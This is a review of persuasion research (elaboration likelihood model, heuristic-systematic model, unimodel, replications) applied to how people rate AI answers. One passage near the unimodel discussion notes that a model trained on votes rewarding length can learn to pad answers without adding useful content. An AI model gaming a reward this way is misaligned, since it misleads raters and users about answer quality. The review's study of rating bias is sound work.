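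*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes two experiments that varied how much an issue affected people's chances of getting outcomes they wanted. The first relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, and the second varied knowledge experimentally. In both, higher stakes made people respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments, but only if they knew little about the topic.

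This counts against the idea that people with little knowledge cannot judge arguments, since raising the stakes should not have helped them if they couldn't. Perhaps the least knowledgeable students in Milwaukee could weigh the biologist's arguments but had too little reason to do so. Annotators working outside their field might also judge better if they had more reason to care about the result, provided that a layperson can spot what is wrong with the answer.

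### Judging an argument valid without being persuaded

The least knowledgeable students could tell good arguments from bad, as their other ratings show, although their opinions suggest otherwise. After giving their opinions, all the students rated how strong, well thought out, convincing and fair the message was. The researchers averaged these ratings into a validity score out of 15. Students also rated the speaker's expertise. The table shows how many points strong arguments or long messages added to each rating, calculated from the published means.

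| Items listed | Validity: added by strong arguments | Own opinion: added by strong arguments | Own opinion: added by length | Speaker's expertise: added by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.1 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| More than 6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The least knowledgeable students rated strong arguments 4.1 points higher for validity than weak ones, nearly as large a gap as among the most knowledgeable. They also listed more favourable thoughts and fewer objections after strong arguments. Yet strong arguments persuaded them no more than weak ones did.

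Wood and colleagues suggest that these students went by superficial signs of quality. A reader can see that the *Wall Street Journal* is a better authority than a friend's father without knowing anything about energy policy. They add that the students may not have trusted such judgments enough to change their minds.

The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Students gave their opinions before the experimenter said she wanted their reactions to the interview, and some may not have assessed the arguments until then. If so, asking for an assessment first might have made their opinions consistent with it, but the experiment did not test this.

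Both explanations give a developer reason to collect separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, as well as an overall preference. A rater's accuracy score may contain information that the preference does not reflect, and the developer can decide how much weight to give it. Because the two can differ, a rater who scores accuracy sensibly may not give sensible preferences.

Separate scores can have biases of their own. If people judge validity by the presence of a respectable source, an AI answer with an invented citation may score well. In the 1985 experiment, students also rated the speaker as more expert when his message was long (F = 3.79, p = 0.05). Most of this effect came from the most knowledgeable students, who gave the speaker 2.2 more points for a long message, although its length barely affected their opinions. The differences between groups were not significant,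 so this pattern may be due to chance. But it would be unwise to assume that length doesn't bias experts' scores for how knowledgeable an answer sounds.

People without specialist knowledge may do better as raters than the opinion results suggest. Rating an AI answer is closer to rating the biologist's message than to deciding whether to protect the environment. When rating validity, even the least knowledgeable students distinguished strong from weak arguments, and length had no significant effect in any group.

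How much better knowledgeable raters do depends on the kind of mistake they have to catch. The weak arguments in this experiment had flaws that anyone could see. One dismissed the environment because everybody would soon be dead. But a wrong drug dose looks much like a correct one to a rater who doesn't know the drug, so that rater may rely on whatever else distinguishes the two answers.

### Distraction, time and comprehension

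Researchers can randomly assign other limits on ability, such as distraction or lack of time, which avoids the main problem with the Milwaukee experiment. For example, Petty, Wells and Brock controlled the distraction in their 1976 experiment, so greater interest in the topic cannot explain why undistracted people responded more to the difference between strong and weak arguments.

That finding concerns arguments. Ratneshwar and Chaiken's *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion* (1991) offers better evidence that people turn to a cue when they can't properly take in the content. They asked people to evaluate a new product and described its inventor as either an expert or a novice. In one study, they varied how long people could look at the product's description, and in the other, whether people had background knowledge that would help them understand it. The inventor's expertise influenced what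 people thought of the product only when comprehension was low.

These studies are the closest of the laboratory experiments here to a hurried annotator's situation, because the researchers limited people's time and found that they relied more on a cue, the inventor's expertise. People short of time would probably also use length as a cue, but a longer answer takes longer to read, which isn't a problem with an inventor's credentials. A rater with three minutes might favour the long answer because it looks thorough, or the short one because it is the only one they managed to finish.

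In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken also found that when people could not understand a message, they blamed the source and thought less of the message as a result. So raters who lack ability may judge difficult material more harshly, as well as rely more on cues. Suppose that one AI answer explains a tax rule correctly in technical language and another explains it simply but wrongly. Raters who don't understand the technical answer may conclude that it is badly written and prefer the wrong one. Some of them will be right that a clearer answer was possible.

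Telling annotators to be careful probably won't solve these problems by itself. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo distinguish motivation, which involves fairly conscious intentions, from ability, which can affect scrutiny without any such intention. An annotator who intends to check every claim may still lack the time.

### Knowledge that favours one side

Hiring experts could reduce reliance on cues if that reliance comes from lack of knowledge. But knowledge can also bias elaboration, since a knowledgeable person may know many more arguments for one side than for the other.

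The Milwaukee results offer some evidence of this. Students started strongly in favour of preservation, and those who could list the most about it changed their views least, ending at an average of 3.4, compared with 4.6 for those who could list the least. The most knowledgeable students also wrote more negative thoughts about the interview than the others, but no more positive ones. Their knowledge seems to have helped them mainly to find objections.

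It isn't clear that this was bias in the sense of a mistake. Three new arguments should usually change a person's mind less if they already have a lot of evidence about the issue. The most knowledgeable students also rated the strong arguments about as valid as the least knowledgeable did (10.3 and 10.5), so they seem to have been willing to admit that an opponent had made a good case. The Purdue results are similarly ambiguous. Higher stakes did not make knowledgeable people more responsive to argument quality, which the dissertation attributes to their more firmly established attitudes. Such attitudes can come from prejudice or from having already thought about the issue.

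A better test of bias would compare how knowledgeable people rate equally strong arguments for and against their own view. Wood and colleagues used only arguments against preservation, so they could not make this comparison.

Expert raters are therefore most clearly better than lay raters when an answer contains something they can check. An economist comparing two answers about the minimum wage is more likely than a layperson to notice that one misreports a study. But the economist may also find it much easier to think of objections to an answer whose conclusion they reject.

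## Task importance and ambiguous evidence: the 1994 experiment on source credibility

A peripheral cue can bias careful reading, just as an expert's existing opinions can. Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found evidence of this in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). They varied how much people's judgments seemed to matter, the source of a product description, and the quality of its arguments. Unlike the examination and razor experiments, theirs included a message that was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. Raters who compare two competent AI answers often face similarly ambiguous evidence.

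### The answering machine

The participants judged the XT-100, a new telephone answering machine. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount, the researchers told some of them that only a few people were taking part, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be available in their area. They told the rest that many people were taking part, that individual opinions were unimportant, and that the machine would be available elsewhere.

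Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, or to a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two. Participants gave their opinion of the machine and then listed their thoughts about the description.

The researchers used the lists to work out how the source affected opinions. If *Consumer Reports* made people like the machine more without changing their thoughts about it, people had probably applied a rule such as "trust *Consumer Reports*". If it made their thoughts more favourable, and those thoughts predicted their opinions, the source had probably changed how they read the arguments.

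| Importance | Arguments | What influenced opinions of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source alone |
| High | Clear, and at odds with the source's reputation | The arguments alone |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source's reputation | The arguments and the source, independently |
| High | Ambiguous | The arguments and the source, which also biased people's thoughts about the arguments |

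When the task seemed unimportant, people liked the machine more if the description came from *Consumer Reports*, whatever arguments it contained. This result is more extreme than that of the razor experiment, where students who expected to choose toothpaste still responded somewhat to the quality of the arguments. One possible reason is that nobody had told those students that their opinions were unimportant.

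When the task seemed important and the arguments were clear, people read carefully, and the source influenced them only if the arguments fit its reputation. When *Consumer Reports* gave weak arguments or Kmart gave strong ones, only the arguments affected opinions. The source had a separate effect too when *Consumer Reports* gave strong arguments or Kmart gave weak ones. If length works the same way, a long answer that really is better will get a higher score than it would for its content alone.

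When the arguments were ambiguous, careful readers had more favourable thoughts about the same description if it came from *Consumer Reports* than if it came from Kmart. For example, if a description mentioned an unusual number of settings, a reader who trusted the source might think the machine sounded versatile, while one who distrusted it might think it sounded fiddly. Readers' thoughts about the description then influenced their opinions of the machine, and the source also influenced those opinions directly.

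### How good the evidence for biased reading is

Participants listed their thoughts after giving their opinions, so they could have formed an opinion from the source and then written down thoughts that justified it. The low-importance groups provide some evidence against this. They also relied on the source, but the thoughts they listed did not account for its effect on their opinions. If participants were only justifying their opinions, one might expect these groups to have done so too, although people who have just heard that their opinions are unimportant may not bother to justify them.

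A later study of political messages found a similar pattern. Chung and Waheed (2016), in *“Biased” Systematic and Heuristic Processing of Politicians’ Messages*, asked 183 American students to read statements on the Cuban embargo and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They attributed the same statements either to the student's preferred candidate in the 2008 presidential election or to a candidate from the other party. The candidate's name affected opinions directly among students with little interest in politics, and indirectly, by influencing their thoughts about the statement, among those with more interest. But these students also gave their opinions before listing their thoughts. In addition, the researchers measured interest in politics rather than assigning it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

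Chung and Waheed also describe a 2003 experiment by Ziegler and Diehl that varied the clarity of politicians' arguments. When the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, people agreed more with the strong ones, whichever politician made them. When the arguments were ambiguous, people had more favourable thoughts and agreed more if they came from a preferred politician. This supports the idea that a cue can influence even careful readers when the arguments are ambiguous.

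*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a preliminary experiment that varied mood instead of importance. Psychologists have often found that sad people scrutinise messages more than happy people do. Here, a credible source influenced sad participants more than happy ones when the message was ambiguous, and it biased their thoughts about the message. Mood is a less direct way to change how carefully people read, but the researchers could assign it, unlike a lasting interest in politics.

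The word "biased" can make these readers sound more mistaken than they were. *Consumer Reports* is a better guide to a product than its seller's pamphlet, and it makes sense to rely more on a trustworthy source when the other evidence is unclear. A reader could still rely on it too much by interpreting each doubtful argument in light of the source and then giving the source extra weight in the final judgment, which would count the same evidence twice. Both effects appeared in the ambiguous condition, but the experiment had no correct opinion of the XT-100 to measure them against. Chaiken and Ledgerwood also give the direction of the effects but not their size, so it isn't clear whether the source influenced careful readers a little or a lot.

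The experiment tested only source credibility, so it is an inference that the length of an AI answer could bias careful readers in the same way. If it does, their reliance on length will be harder to defend than reliance on *Consumer Reports*, because length is a poorer guide to an answer's accuracy than the magazine is to a product's quality.

### When two answers are close or hard to check

Suppose a conscientious annotator compares two plausible answers about whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, one of which is longer and has headings. If its appearance leads the annotator to expect a thorough answer, an extra exception to the rule may look like a sign of expertise, when it might otherwise have looked like a digression. The annotator may read every word and still not notice that the answer's appearance affected this judgment.

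Greater motivation should help this annotator notice a clear flaw, but it cannot settle a question when the available evidence is ambiguous. A reference answer, or time and permission to look up the law, might help more because it would make the evidence less ambiguous. If the two answers are equally accurate, however, checking accuracy will not show which is better, and a small preference for length could decide the vote.

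People can sometimes correct for a bias. Moskowitz (2005) explains in *Dual-Process Models* that they must know something is influencing them, want to remove its influence, have some idea of which way it pushes them, and have enough mental capacity to adjust. An annotator who wants to be fair but has never suspected that headings affect their judgment is certain to meet only the second condition. Telling annotators about the bias would help with the first, but they would still have to guess how much to adjust.

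Higher stakes may even increase a cue's influence on some people. In the HSM, personal relevance can make people look harder for both cues and arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, cite a 1988 experiment by Sorrentino and colleagues on people high in "certainty orientation", a preference for what is already clear and familiar. A source's expertise influenced these people more when the issue was personally relevant.

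Anonymous AI answers have no source label like *Consumer Reports*, but raters may still judge how expert an answer seems. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, gave 97 psychology students in Basel an article proposing changes to their degree requirements. Its supposed author was either an advanced psychology student or a less advanced chemistry student. On a nine-point scale, strong arguments raised ratings of the author's expertise by about 1.6 points, while better credentials raised them by 0.7. The impression of expertise seemed to explain part of the arguments' effect on students' opinions of the proposal.

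An AI answer that opens with a correct technical explanation could gain credibility in the same way, and a rater might then judge a doubtful claim later in the answer generously. Reimer and colleagues did not test that last step. If it happens, hiding the model's name will not remove the cue, because the cue comes from the answer's content.

### Contradictions that make people read closely

Raters with little motivation may still read closely if something surprises them. In two experiments published in 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken told people what other consumers thought of a product, then gave them a message that either agreed with those opinions or contradicted them. They varied the importance of the task in one experiment and told everyone it was unimportant in the other. People who thought the task was important read closely whichever message they got, while those who thought it unimportant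 did so only when the message contradicted what they had heard.

The product was again the XT-100. According to Moskowitz, participants read that 81 per cent of 300 consumers who had used it were extremely satisfied, and then read a testing agency's report that compared it with competing machines. Those who received a negative report thought more about the machine's performance on particular points and remembered more of the details in a surprise memory test, whereas those who received a positive report thought more about its overall quality.

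People who read the negative report were less confident in their rating of the machine, but they wanted no more confidence than the others did. This fits the sufficiency principle, because the surprising report left them less sure than they wanted to be even though they still thought the task unimportant. But in the comparison Moskowitz describes, the surprising report was also the unfavourable one, and people may study bad news about a product more closely whether or not it surprises them. The drop in confidence makes surprise the more likely explanation but does not rule out the other.

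The results from 1991 and 1994 seem to conflict. In 1994, people who thought the task unimportant ignored weak arguments from *Consumer Reports*, although weak arguments from a respected magazine ought to be surprising. A likely explanation is that every description in the 1994 experiment was favourable. A careless reader would see *Consumer Reports* recommending the machine, as expected, and would not notice that the reasons were poor without evaluating them. In 1991, even a careless reader could see that the testing agency disliked a machine that most of its users loved.

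If this explanation is right, a rater who is skimming may catch a glaring error and miss a subtle one. In the annotation task described earlier, the claim about mayonnaise being used as a weapon clashes with what anyone expects from advice on beef patties. An answer that gives last year's tax threshold would look wrong only to a rater who knows this year's figure. The experiments did not vary how obvious an error was, so this is a prediction rather than a finding.

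How glaring an error is also depends on the rater. A tax adviser might notice the wrong threshold immediately and read the rest of the answer with more suspicion. A layperson might notice only if the other answer gave a different figure. They might then do some checking, but if they can't find out which figure is right, they may still vote based on layout or tone. If both answers give the same wrong figure, comparing them won't reveal the error.

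Developers who plant errors to find careless annotators should therefore vary how obvious the errors are. Annotators who catch nine out of ten absurd statements might catch far fewer outdated figures.

Some surprises make people read less closely. Petty, Fleming and colleagues contrast the 1991 result with studies in which people scrutinised a message less when its source took an unexpected position. For example, a politician from an oil-producing region who supports a carbon tax may seem to have been persuaded by the facts, so listeners feel less need to check the argument. Users might likewise trust an AI answer more when it mentions a limitation or contradicts them, whether or not the answer deserves that trust.

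### What raters know about the use of their judgments

The 1994 instructions led the high-importance groups to believe that their opinions would count for more, that fewer people shared the job, and that they might be able to get the machine themselves. Because the instructions changed these beliefs together, the experiment cannot show which of them made the groups read more carefully. Raters of AI answers often hold some of these beliefs without the others.

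The annotators described earlier were warned against careless work or asked to focus on substance, but these instructions did not include how much difference one person's judgment would make.

The 1994 experiment changed how much influence participants believed they had. An annotator's judgment may matter a lot, especially when only a few people score each pair of answers, but an annotator who does not know how a developer uses the scores has no particular reason to believe this. A developer could truthfully tell annotators how few people will judge each pair, but it would be harder to give them a personal use for the answer.

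Each Arena vote counts for little, like the opinions of the low-importance groups, but voters who need the answer have a personal use for it, like people who could buy the machine locally. The experiment can't predict which of these will affect voters more. Researchers could tell some voters how little one vote changes the ranking, record whether each voter needed the answer, and see whether the voters they told catch fewer planted errors.

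The timing of such a message may matter too. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock that Moskowitz describes, people gave too much weight to whatever they read first about another person, unless they learned before reading that they would have to account for their impressions. Moskowitz adds that accountability tends to produce the kind of thinking the audience wants, which is not always accurate.

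## Replications, and the dispute over whether cues differ from arguments

The examination, razor and environment experiments had at most 160 participants each, and some of their most important results only just reached statistical significance. Researchers have since run much larger tests of a related prediction about people who enjoy thinking. Other researchers accept the original results but argue that these depended on the materials, because the experimenters nearly always paired short, simple cues with longer or more demanding arguments.

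### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a person's liking for effortful thought. Psychologists measure it by asking people how well statements about enjoying complex thinking describe them. In the ELM, it is a lasting source of motivation, so argument quality should matter more to high scorers. If that is right, a developer could get better ratings by hiring annotators who score high.

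In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris recruited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a measure of need for cognition, gave them strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive examination, and asked how good and how persuasive the arguments were. As predicted, students rated the strong arguments much higher overall, and those with a high need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments.

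In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project published an attempt to repeat ten psychological findings, including this one, with students in the United States and Canada. The table compares its result with the original and a 2017 follow-up. Each percentage is the share of the variation in people's judgments that the interaction explains, after setting aside the variation explained by the experiment's other factors.

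| Experiment | Participants | Share explained by the interaction | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1983 | About 114 | 17% | 6% to 29% |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | 2,365 | 0.005% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Follow-up with a revised procedure, 2017 | 1,219 (both procedures) | 2.4% | 0.6% to 5.3% |

Students in Many Labs 3 again rated the strong arguments higher than the weak ones, but only by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 in the 1983 study. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to how much higher they rated the strong arguments, even when the researchers compared only students who scored in the top and bottom thirds for need for cognition.

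The procedure might have hidden a real effect. Many Labs 3 measured need for cognition with six questions, whereas the full scale has 34 and is more reliable. By the usual formula, this lower reliability would shrink the interaction's share of the variation by about a quarter, which is far too little to explain why the interaction disappeared. The small gap in quality between the two sets of arguments is a more plausible explanation, since even a careful reader cannot sharply distinguish arguments of similar quality. But the interactions were no larger at sites with larger gaps, and may have been smaller.

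Petty and Cacioppo pointed out possible limitations of the Many Labs 3 replication, and in 2017 Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them by comparing its procedure with a revised one. Only the revised procedure produced the predicted interaction. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues repeated this comparison at nine sites in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017). They also found the interaction with the revised procedure, though it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had reported. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 procedure (p = 0.135), but they still recommended using the revised one, with large samples, in future research.

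The confidence interval from Many Labs 3 ends at 0.2 per cent and the one from the revised procedure begins at 0.6 per cent, which suggests that the procedure matters, although the participants differed too. The p-value of 0.135 does not show that the procedures work equally well. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists only Many Labs 3, omits the 2017 result, and records the outcome as "mixed".

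The effect therefore probably exists but is much smaller than it looked in 1983. A share of 2.4 per cent means the gap between strong and weak arguments grows by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of need for cognition. The original study exaggerated the effect partly by leaving out the middle third of students, but that alone would not normally double it.

A developer who hired raters with a high need for cognition might gain something, but should not expect a large improvement. Enjoying thinking also doesn't guarantee good judgment about what is true. *Science vs. Conspiracy Theory about COVID-19* predicted from the ELM that people with a high need for cognition would believe conspiracy-theory posts less, but found that they believed them more.

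The students in Many Labs 3 rated the arguments themselves, which is closer to an annotator's job than giving an opinion on examinations. In the Milwaukee experiment, even the least knowledgeable students distinguished strong from weak arguments when asked to rate them. Perhaps asking people to assess an argument makes most of them examine it, whether or not they enjoy thinking. If so, need for cognition would matter more for arena voters, who only have to say which answer they prefer, than for annotators who must score accuracy separately.

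### Stiff's alternative: limited capacity

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, questioned the ELM's account of attention. Stiff took the model to mean that people must choose between processing a message's content and processing cues such as the speaker's credentials, and argued that research on attention had already shown that people can process two things at once. In one experiment, people listened for a digit among nonsense syllables. A hint about which digit to expect sped up their responses by about 115 milliseconds whether they heard one item or two together, which suggests that they processed the two items in parallel.

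Stiff proposed a different model, borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In this model, the capacity people make available for thought grows with the demands of the task, up to a limit. Someone who does not care about a message uses little capacity, so neither its arguments nor its source has much effect. Someone moderately interested has enough capacity for both. A highly involved person spends nearly all of it on the arguments and has little left for the source. The influence of arguments should therefore rise steadily with involvement, while the influence of the source should rise and then fall.

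To test this, Stiff combined 31 estimates, from 19 publications, of how much supporting information affected attitudes, and 10 estimates of the effect of source credibility. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error. A larger correlation means a stronger effect.

| Effect on attitudes | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting information, by involvement | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
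| Source credibility, by involvement | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Supporting information, by knowledge | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Source credibility, by knowledge | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The first two rows fit Stiff's predictions. The ELM also predicts the rise in the first row, but if cues simply lose influence as people think more, credibility should have had its largest effect at low involvement.

The evidence for the peak in the middle is fragile because it rests on four estimates. Few of the studies had varied involvement, so Stiff asked five doctoral students to estimate participants' involvement from each study's topic and publication date. Stiff put the results of studies that had varied involvement in the low and high columns, so the moderate column comes entirely from other experiments, which may have used more impressive sources or different topics. An experiment that used the same message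 at three levels of involvement would be a much better test, as Stiff recognised.

"Supporting information" was also a broad category. Some studies added evidence or extra arguments, some replaced general statements with specific data, and others varied the quality of the arguments. A person who only counts arguments would respond to some of these changes without evaluating any of the arguments.

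Defenders of the ELM can answer the theoretical criticism because, as Kruglanski and Thompson note, the model predicts that cues and arguments will have some joint influence at most levels of elaboration. They can also explain the peak, since the model predicts that moderately motivated people may use the source to decide whether a message is worth reading. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues, a socially attractive source made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, apparently because people read them more carefully. If most of the messages in Stiff's moderate group had decent arguments, a credible source could have made them more persuasive in the same way. However, this flexibility means that a rise, a fall or a peak in a source's influence can all be made to fit the theory afterwards.

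The results for knowledge did not fully match either the ELM's prediction or Stiff's. The ELM implies that people who know more about a topic should respond more to evidence and less to credibility, whereas Stiff expected them to respond more to both, because knowledge makes processing more efficient. Knowledge made little difference to the effect of supporting information, and credibility had the least effect on people who knew least. Stiff suggests that knowledgeable people may have thought of more counterarguments, which could have cancelled out the benefit of understanding the evidence. But the same five doctoral students had estimated the participants' knowledge, so the experiments that measured or manipulated knowledge directly deserve more weight.

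Stiff's account would still be worth testing on people who rate AI answers, because it makes the distinctive prediction that raters with a mild interest in the question are more susceptible to an answer's appearance than raters with no interest. If so, a bonus that made bored annotators moderately attentive could increase the influence of both formatting and accuracy.

### Cues and arguments as two kinds of evidence

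In 1999, Kruglanski and Thompson argued that cues and arguments persuade people in the same way. They called their theory the unimodel because it has one process, whereas the ELM and HSM have two. In this process, people reach a conclusion by combining a piece of evidence with a rule they already believe.

Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, who says that freon damages the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener believes that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and accepts the conclusion because freon damages it. Another believes that experts are usually right, and accepts the conclusion because Dr Smith is an expert. Under the ELM and HSM, the first listener would normally be described as weighing an argument and the second as using a cue. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that both reasoned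 from a rule and a fact to a conclusion.

They accept that some evidence is better or easier to use than other evidence. It can be more or less relevant, complex or noticeable, and it can come early or late. They claim that these properties determine how motivation and ability affect persuasion, and that cues as a class do not differ from arguments as a class on any of them. They compare cues and arguments to tablets and caplets of the same painkiller. A particular tablet may contain a larger dose than a particular caplet, but the effect depends on the dose rather than the form.

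Kruglanski and Thompson still had to explain why so many experiments had found that motivation affects cues and arguments in opposite ways. They examined 13 prominent ELM and HSM experiments, including the 1981 examination study and the 1994 answering-machine study. In all 13, the cue looked easier to process than the arguments. It came before the arguments in nine and at the same time in the other four. In the answering-machine study, for instance, a short statement identifying the source came before a 450-word description. Unmotivated participants may therefore have relied on the source because it was easy to process, rather than because it was a cue.

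### Making the source hard to read about

Kruglanski and Thompson, working with Scott Spiegel, tested this explanation by lengthening the information about the source. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page CV of David Whittaker, then his letter supporting comprehensive examinations. In one version of the CV, Whittaker had published and lectured on university curricula, while in the other his work was on physical education for young children with special needs. All the students read the same letter, which contained four fairly weak arguments and two strong ones.

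One experiment varied whether the examinations might come to the students' own university. In another, all the students were told that the examinations might come there, but half were asked to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. A third repeated the distraction experiment and added a condition in which a two-sentence summary of about 50 words replaced the CV. Students rated their opinion of the examinations from −4 to +4. The table shows how many points the expert version added, calculated from the published means.

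| What the experiment varied | Source information | High stakes, no distraction | Low stakes or distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | One page | 1.17 | −0.53 |
| Distraction | One page | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| Distraction and length | One page | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Distraction and length | Two sentences | 1.09 | 1.86 |

With a one-page CV, expertise helped only when students had both a reason and the ability to read carefully. The 1981 experiment found the opposite for its short source label. With a two-sentence summary, expertise helped whether or not students were distracted. The third experiment is the most informative because it compared short and long source information directly. The effect of distraction differed significantly between the two (F = 6.10, against a threshold of about 3.9), although the eight groups had only about 16 students each.

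The results do not fit the unimodel perfectly. If students with low stakes or a number to remember had simply failed to take in the CV, expertise should have made no difference to them. Instead, the less qualified Whittaker did better with them in all three experiments. The reversals in the first two could easily be due to chance, but the unimodel does not predict even a consistent tendency in that direction.

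In a fourth experiment, with 174 students, Kruglanski and Thompson left out the source and compared short arguments with long ones. Students read two one-sentence arguments for the examinations and then six longer ones, with the quality of each set varied separately. When the examinations were ten years away, making the short arguments strong raised opinions by 1.27 points, while making the long ones strong raised them by only 0.08. When the examinations might come the next year, the figures were 0.20 and 1.61. The short arguments had more effect when the stakes were low, just as cues had in earlier experiments, but the interaction between stakes and the quality of the short arguments was barely significant (F = 3.99, threshold 3.90).

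The short arguments also came first, so this experiment cannot show whether their length or their position mattered. Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledge an apparently conflicting 1994 result. Haugtvedt and Wegener gave people two opposing messages of similar strength, and people with little at stake gave more weight to the last message, while people with more at stake gave more weight to the first. Kruglanski and Thompson suggest that people with more at stake may have made up their minds during the first message.

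Familiar wording can also make an argument easy to use. A 1997 study by Howard found that people who were uninvolved, distracted or low in need for cognition were more persuaded by "don't put all your eggs in one basket" than by "don't risk everything on a single venture", although the two phrases give the same advice at about the same length. A hurried rater might likewise prefer an AI answer that puts a doubtful claim in a familiar phrase over one that explains the issue precisely.

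### How the older theories can respond

Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) can reply that the model allows information about the source to serve as an argument. On this view, a long CV had more effect on careful readers because they used it to judge whether the source understood universities, and the experiments confirm the ELM.

This reply has the same weakness as the explanation of the shampoo result, because it classifies the CV only after the result is known. Petty and Cacioppo wrote that complicated reasoning about matters other than the arguments still counts as peripheral. Inferring from someone's publications that his proposal must be sound seems to fit that description just as well.

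The HSM has less trouble with careful readers who use a cue, because in that model personal relevance can make people look harder for cues. But the model also describes heuristic processing as taking little effort, so it needs an explanation for cues that take a lot of effort to use. The natural explanation is that people stop relying on a cue when it takes too much effort to extract. Anyone who accepts this also accepts much of what Kruglanski and Thompson wanted to establish.

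Both theories offer another explanation. Whittaker's letter mixed strong and weak arguments, and in the answering-machine experiment a credible source biased careful readers' thoughts about a mixed message. The long CV might have biased students' thoughts about the letter in the same way. To check, Kruglanski and Thompson asked students to list their thoughts after giving their opinions. Thoughts about the letter's arguments did not account for the effects of the long CV, but thoughts about examinations in general and new arguments the students had come up with accounted for part of them. When the source information was only two sentences long, thoughts about the letter's arguments did account for the effect of expertise, as in the answering-machine experiment.

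The theories may differ more in terminology than in their accounts of what people do. A careful reader who learns that an author is an expert may think of more reasons to agree. Whether this counts as weighing evidence or as a cue biasing elaboration is partly a matter of definition. The disagreement about effort is more substantial, because the unimodel predicts that the usual pattern will reverse when the cue is hard to process and the argument is easy.

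Under the unimodel, someone who votes for the longer AI answer is following a rule that longer answers are better, so a criticism of that vote should address how often the rule is right. O'Keefe similarly notes that it can be perfectly rational for a non-expert to rely on an expert where knowledge is specialised. Length may be a reasonable guide if models write long answers only when there is more useful content to include. It becomes a worse guide once developers train models on votes that reward length, since a model can learn to add words without adding anything useful.

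### What makes an argument strong

The claim that careful people respond to argument quality is also open to question, because Petty and Cacioppo sort arguments into strong and weak by the thoughts they prompt in pretest readers who are told to think about them. This method lets researchers prepare their materials without a theory of good reasoning, but it does not establish that the strong arguments are better than the weak ones.

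The prediction that strong arguments persuade careful readers may be circular. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) recounts O'Keefe's 1990 objection that if strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would conclude that something had gone wrong with the experiment. Finding that such arguments do persuade careful readers is then like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".

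The objection applies most clearly to the involved groups, who in effect repeat the pretest. It has less force against the finding that uninvolved people respond less to the same arguments, because the pretest does not guarantee that result. Many Labs 3 shows that the predicted interaction can fail to appear. Petty and Cacioppo responded by questioning the procedure, as O'Keefe would have expected, but Luttrell and colleagues then tested some of the suspected faults, which is the proper way to check such a defence.

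The 2002 study then assessed 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's examination arguments by an independent standard. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, used a checklist of critical questions for different types of reasoning. One strong argument, for example, was that grades had risen because the examination made students work harder, so the judges asked whether something else could have caused the rise. The strong arguments were better by this standard. About 90 per cent of the judges' answers about them were favourable and 3 per cent unfavourable, compared with 71 and 25 per cent for the weak arguments.

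An argument for a policy can be weak because its promised result is unlikely to follow, or because nobody would want that result. An example of the second kind is the argument that the examination would increase students' anxiety. The judges found both kinds of weakness in the weak arguments. In an earlier study by Areni and Lutz, however, ordinary participants thought the strong and weak arguments differed only in how desirable the results were.

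The researchers therefore wrote new arguments for an oral final examination that promised equally desirable results but differed in how well the evidence supported them. In the strong version, grades had risen by 34 per cent at a university that introduced the examination. In the weak version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which could explain the rise. For another argument, that the examination improved teaching, the researchers cited either the education ministry or one of the teachers concerned.

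Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read one version or the other. Half were told that the examination would come to their own university the following year, and half that it would come to Leiden in about ten years. The quality of the evidence had no detectable effect on either group's opinions, but with 15 students per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The thoughts that students listed are more informative, because only 2 out of 302 mentioned any of the planted flaws, even though the researchers had checked in pilot studies that people could see them.

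Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, later varied both kinds of quality. More desirable results made a text more persuasive, but better evidence that they would follow did not. Readers' involvement did not change the effect of either. This challenges the ELM more seriously than the earlier null result, because readers noticed a difference between the texts, but those with more at stake did not respond to it more than the others.

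One study with an independently defined property of arguments did find something like the predicted interaction. In *Social values as arguments*, people judged arguments that appealed to one value in support of another. Agreement was slightly greater when the two values were closely related, but only among people with a high need for cognition. These people also relied more on how plausible they found an argument. But the effect of relatedness was small, and an argument that links related values is not necessarily sound.

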